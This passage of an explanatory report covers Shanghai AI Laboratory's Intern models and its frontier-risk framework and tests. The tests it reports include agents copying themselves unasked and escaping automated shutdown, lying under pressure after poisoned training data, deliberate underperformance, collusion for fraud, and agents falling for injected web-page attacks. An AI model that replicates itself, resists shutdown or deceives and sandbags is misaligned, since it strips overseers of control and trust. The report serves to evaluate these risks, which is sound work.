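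The laboratory also leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which puts AI processors on satellites. The first twelve satellites went into orbit in May 2025. Satellites normally send raw data to the ground for processing. With enough computing on board, they can analyse images in orbit and send down only the results, which saves time and radio capacity. Power and cooling are scarce in orbit, so the constellation cannot replace a training cluster like Cloud Brain.

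### Shanghai's Intern models

Shanghai AI Laboratory calls its model family Intern, or 书生 (scholar) in Chinese. The first models, from 2021, were for computer vision. InternLM, a general language model, came in 2023, and the family has since moved towards science. Intern-S1, which works with both text and images, followed in 2025. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) took the series to about a trillion parameters in March. The main model as of August 2026, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, has fewer than half as many.

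It is the same size as Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of training as continual pre-training, which normally means further training of an existing model. The laboratory therefore probably built on Alibaba's model.

In that first stage, the team trained the model on scientific text and on images of whole pages, which preserve figures, tables and layout. They then trained two specialist models from the same starting point, one for reasoning and one to act as an agent, which uses tools over many steps. They drew on public collections of about 215,000 programming and computer-terminal tasks to train the agent. They kept the solutions and final tests out of its workspace so that it could not earn rewards by copying or changing them.

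Finally, they merged the specialists into a single student model by distillation. The student generated answers, the relevant specialist scored each word fragment, and they trained the student to be more likely to produce the fragments that scored higher.

The team also tested a way to add expertise without retraining the model. A separate memory of 4 billion parameters makes its own prediction of the next word fragment, and a small router decides how much weight, λ, to give it:

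final prediction = (1 − λ) × main model + λ × memory

A biology memory raised the average score on 21 biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32. Scores rose on 14 tasks and fell on seven.

### How do they compare with company models?

Bai and colleagues compared Intern-S2-Preview-397B with four Chinese company models and three American ones. A selection of the scores, where higher is better, shows a clear pattern:

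| Test | Subject | Intern-S2-Preview | Best Chinese company model | Best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and proteins | 56.9 | 9.1 (DeepSeek-V4-pro) | 13.9 (Gemini-3.1-Pro) |
| SciReasoner | Reasoning across sciences | 64.0 | 51.7 (Kimi-K2.7-Code) | 61.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| MolecularIQ | Molecular structure | 61.5 | 60.9 (GLM-5.2) | 76.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 89.8 | 87.8 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 91.0 (Gemini-3.1-Pro) |
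| ResearchClawBench | Complete research projects | 18.4 | 23.4 (GLM-5.2) | 21.7 (Claude-Opus-4.8) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Long programming tasks | 61.6 | 62.1 (GLM-5.2) | 69.2 (Claude-Opus-4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work in a computer terminal | 67.4 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 84.6 (Claude-Opus-4.8) |

On nine of the 14 science tests but only four of the 11 general ones, Intern-S2-Preview beat every Chinese company model that had a score. Four of these 13 wins were on the six tests that involve images, where only two of the four rival models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.7-Code, had scores. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Intern-S2-Preview on all eight tests of agents, though by less than one point on some programming tests.

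Intern-S2-Preview's huge leads in specialised science call for some caution. Biology-Instructions is a training dataset as well as a benchmark, and Peng Ye is an author of both the benchmark and the model paper. A model trained on this kind of task has a large advantage over a general one. The team also used internal test sets to measure two other large leads, in crystal and protein design. The scores show that specialised training works, but not that Intern-S2-Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at science in general.

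If the laboratory did start from Qwen3.5-397B, that model is the most useful comparison. Intern-S2-Preview scored higher than Qwen on 23 of the 25 tests, including by 16 points on Terminal-Bench and 18 on SWE-Bench Pro. If Qwen was the starting point, the extra training would have improved the model in areas well beyond science.

The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a platform for evaluating foundation models. Other developers can use its testing tools, but the laboratory is helping to set tests in a field where it competes.

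Its latest product for researchers is 书生·端砚 (Shusheng Duanyan), a platform launched in July 2026. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, told Fan and Jiang that it covers the whole path from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. It builds on a first version from 2025, when the laboratory also began bringing scientists and AI developers together under a city plan for AI in science (上海市科委). Scores on ResearchClawBench, which tests whether an agent can get from raw data to a finished research report, give reason to doubt that AI can yet cover that path alone. None of the eight models scored above 24.

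## What does Shanghai AI Laboratory do on AI safety?

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of advanced AI models and tests other developers' models for those risks. Its two test reports, from July 2025 and February 2026, are unusually detailed, but neither covers the laboratory's own Intern models.

### The AI-45° Law

The laboratory bases its safety work on a goal it calls the AI-45° Law. The goal is for capability and safety to advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as the assumption that capability and safety "should ideally be synchronized". Neither axis has an agreed unit, so nobody can measure how far a model is from the line.

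The idea dates from 2024. That July, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, and Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, took part in a safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference, hosted by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise for AI safety (Concordia AI, 2024). At the 2026 conference, Zhou told Fan and Jiang that people used to see development and safety as a tug of war, but he now prefers to compare balancing them to climbing a mountain, where every step up has to be on safe ground. He said a climber should not ignore danger to reach the top, or stand still for the sake of safety.

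Zhou distinguishes the risks of AI as a tool from its risks as a thinking agent. A tool that can attack a network can also repair one. He compares the thinking agent to a tiger cub, which is charming when small but may turn on people once it has grown. He takes the danger seriously, but his view is also an argument for continuing to build AI, and it includes no criterion for when a developer should stop.

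### How the risk framework works

The laboratory and Concordia AI set out rules for stopping in version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025. They divide the risks into four domains. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a page on the laboratory's safety site, lists these domains and the source of each threat. Misuse comes from malicious people. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human oversight. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, for example in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when widespread AI no longer fits existing institutions.

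To judge a particular risk, an assessor looks at three things together:

- the **deployment environment**, meaning where the model runs, who uses it and who oversees it;
- the **threat source**, meaning who or what would cause the harm;
- the **enabling capability**, meaning what the model would have to be able to do.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) bases its risk assessment on three factors: the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the model's enabling capabilities. A capability score alone isn't enough, because the same model can be fairly safe in one environment and dangerous in another. The assessor uses all three factors to identify intolerable outcomes (the red lines) and concrete scenarios that could lead to them (the yellow lines). These lines divide models into three zones.

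| Zone | Meaning | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Yellow line not crossed | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Yellow line crossed, red line not crossed | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Red line crossed | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

One example is self-replication, which the laboratory defines as an AI agent copying its model weights, code and running environment to other machines and starting a working replica without human supervision. The environment in its tests was a Kubernetes cluster, a common system for running software across many machines, where the agent had permission to start new services. The threat source is the model itself. The capability is being able, in turn, to notice a problem, decide that more copies would solve it, issue the right commands and check that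 the copies work.

A yellow line is meant to catch early warnings, such as an agent copying itself in a test cluster without being asked. Liu and colleagues describe the much worse outcome to prevent, in which an agent hides its copies, evades detection and spreads across clusters without permission.

In the 2025 test, the agents had to keep a service running under heavy load, without being told to replicate. Larger models replicated more than smaller ones from the same family, but some very capable models stayed within the limits while others of similar ability made far too many copies. The laboratory placed most models in the green zone and several reasoning models in the yellow zone. The developer of a yellow-zone model might, for example, cap the number of copies or require a person to approve each new service.

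### The July 2025 tests

The laboratory tested 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI in seven areas. None crossed a red line.

| Area | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and independent attacks | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most |
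| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people and other models | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Behaving differently when unmonitored | All green |
| Self-replication | Making unrequested copies | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud | No zone given |

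Shanghai AI Lab also found that safety scores were gradually falling among newly released models in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The biology and chemistry result shows a weakness in the method. The laboratory could measure what a model knew and whether it refused dangerous questions, but it needed detailed threat modelling to work out how much the model would help a real attacker. Without that, it could not place most models in either zone with confidence. It reasonably called its boundaries "preliminary", since assigning a zone from a test score depends heavily on judgement.

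The yellow zone also has a practical problem, because developers can't control the deployment of a model that anyone can download. That was true of 13 of the 18 models, and since most of the 18 were yellow for persuasion, several of those 13 must have been. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, where they say that after releasing an open model, a developer can't restrict access, monitor use or withdraw it. They therefore want pre-release tests to trigger precautions earlier for open models than for closed ones.

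### Version 1.5

In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of its test report, with new work in five areas and a list of 13 newer models. The laboratory ran no new tests on biology, chemistry or collusion. The overview table no longer gives a risk zone for each test, so it is hard to tell which results should have triggered the yellow-zone precautions.

**Cyber offence.** The laboratory built 32 simulated targets, including single machines, networks of several machines, targets that require a chain of attacks, and three sites behind firewalls. An agent had up to five attempts at each target. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. No model completed the longest chain of attacks.

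AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* also states that no model got past a firewall, but its table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 on those targets, or one success in three. The table is probably right, because the overall scores add up only if these successes are included. A note to the table credits the successes to models with reasoning capabilities, although the laboratory lists MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model.

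The scores cover only models available by 31 January 2026, when the laboratory ended its evaluation. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker might get the same models to do more than the tests did.

For defence, the laboratory paired an attacking agent with one that repairs the flaws the attacker finds. After five rounds, the repairs stopped 90% of attacks without breaking the service. When agents cooperated on repairs instead, they broke the service in up to 60% of cases. This is one of the more useful results, because a repair that shuts down a website can look like a success unless the test also checks that the service still works.

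**Persuasion.** Ten models tried to change another AI model's opinion and succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a separate voting test, they succeeded in 65% to 94%. These rates are weak evidence of how well the models would persuade voters, because a model that gives way easily is a poor substitute for a person.

The laboratory then trained two small Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. It reports that the average shift in opinion fell by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger, though the eight scores behind the first figure imply a fall of about 60%. This training protects an AI model from being persuaded, but it doesn't make a persuasive model less persuasive or protect the people who talk to it.

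**Deception.** Liu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into clean training data for four open models. When 1% of the data was wrong, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B lied under pressure about 30 percentage points more often than before, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B about 24 points more. The effect spread beyond medicine. Cleaner data reduced the problem but did not remove it, so developers can't rely on filtering training data alone.

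Some agents save actions that earned good feedback and reuse them later. This can reinforce bad behaviour, such as giving customers unauthorised refunds. With such a memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in customer service rose from 0% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 0% in all four fields tested. These figures are rough because the tests covered only 40 cases across the four fields.

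The laboratory also let agents search online for code, some of it malicious. Every model used the malicious code in more than 80% of 371 cases. A simple safety reminder cut the rate from 95% to 3% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but barely changed it for Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Liu and colleagues conclude that reminders give only superficial protection. This conclusion is too sweeping for this test, but it fits the memory test, where GPT-5.2 remained at 100% in customer service even with a reminder.

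In one experiment, the laboratory let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instructions. It then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models, and all four fell for fewer attacks hidden in web pages, which was better than expected. The improvement ranged from slight to considerable. However, many popular Moltbook posts were about security, so agents might pick up worse habits on a different forum.

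**Self-replication.** The new test reused the models of 2025. The agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Fourteen of the 21 model versions never escaped by setting up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs with extended reasoning off and in 40% with it on.

Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence about survival under threat, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the agent was instructed to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running. A human engineer might well have responded the same way. In the example they print, the agent had the cluster start another copy of a stored software package, but it did not copy its own weights to an outside machine. The excess copies are more worrying. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most excess copies, yet escaped in only 20% of runs.

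### Framework 2.0 and the 2026 conference

The laboratory and Concordia AI have since written version 2.0 of the framework. Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and the model company Z.AI (Zhipu), based their guide for open models on it. They kept its red and yellow lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, and added a fourth dimension, societal resilience, to the original three. This is the clearest case of another Chinese developer using the laboratory's scheme, though co-writing a guide does not commit Z.AI to withholding a model.

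*多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (CCTV News, 2026) reports that a safety forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026 released five outputs, including technical tools, grading standards and emergency plans. CCTV did not name the laboratory as an author of any of them. Zhou spoke at the forum, and Concordia AI launched a new version of its own risk-monitoring platform there. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter later reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, which is much more worrying than the laboratory's 2025 results.

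### How much weight does the work carry?

The main gap is that none of the laboratory's own Intern models are among the 18 models in the first report or the 13 in version 1.5. This matters most in biology, where Intern-S2-Preview had one of its largest leads and where the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone even for general models. High scores on scientific tasks don't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, but they are a good reason to run the tests the laboratory already has.

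The framework is also guidance, with no known regulator or law behind it. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, has a separate AI safety framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with policies of their own. The laboratory is not among them, possibly because METR counted only companies.

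AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the voluntary safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. The article rightly counts the laboratory's framework as a positive sign. When a state-backed laboratory tells developers to stop at a red line, others have a standard to hold them to.

Zhou's publication page at Tsinghua University describes the 2025 report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names none. His personal standing abroad is easier to confirm, since *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research, lists him on its steering committee alongside Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Members contribute as individuals, so his role does not commit the laboratory to anything.

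The laboratory also has an international role as an institution, through its membership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies that is the country's nearest equivalent to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other states. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes the association as mainly representing China in international discussions rather than testing models at home. There is no clear sign that this has changed, so the laboratory's own reports are better evidence of Chinese safety testing than its membership.

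### Does the Major Project pay for safety?

The Major Project funds research related to safety. Its calls cover robustness, privacy and "safe and trustworthy" AI, and in 2022 the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for a study of AI legislation.

Most of the topics named in the programme's calls are about making AI reliable and lawful, which only partly overlaps with the laboratory's concerns. For example, research on vision systems that work in fog can make them more robust, but it doesn't show whether an agent will copy itself or deceive its developers. The programme may also have supported work on these more extreme risks, but the call topics alone don't establish that.

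No direct evidence connects the laboratory's risk framework or its tests to Major Project money. In the acknowledgements of version 1.5, Liu et al. thank colleagues and Concordia AI but name no grant. The laboratory may have paid for the work from its own budget, or the acknowledgements may omit a grant.
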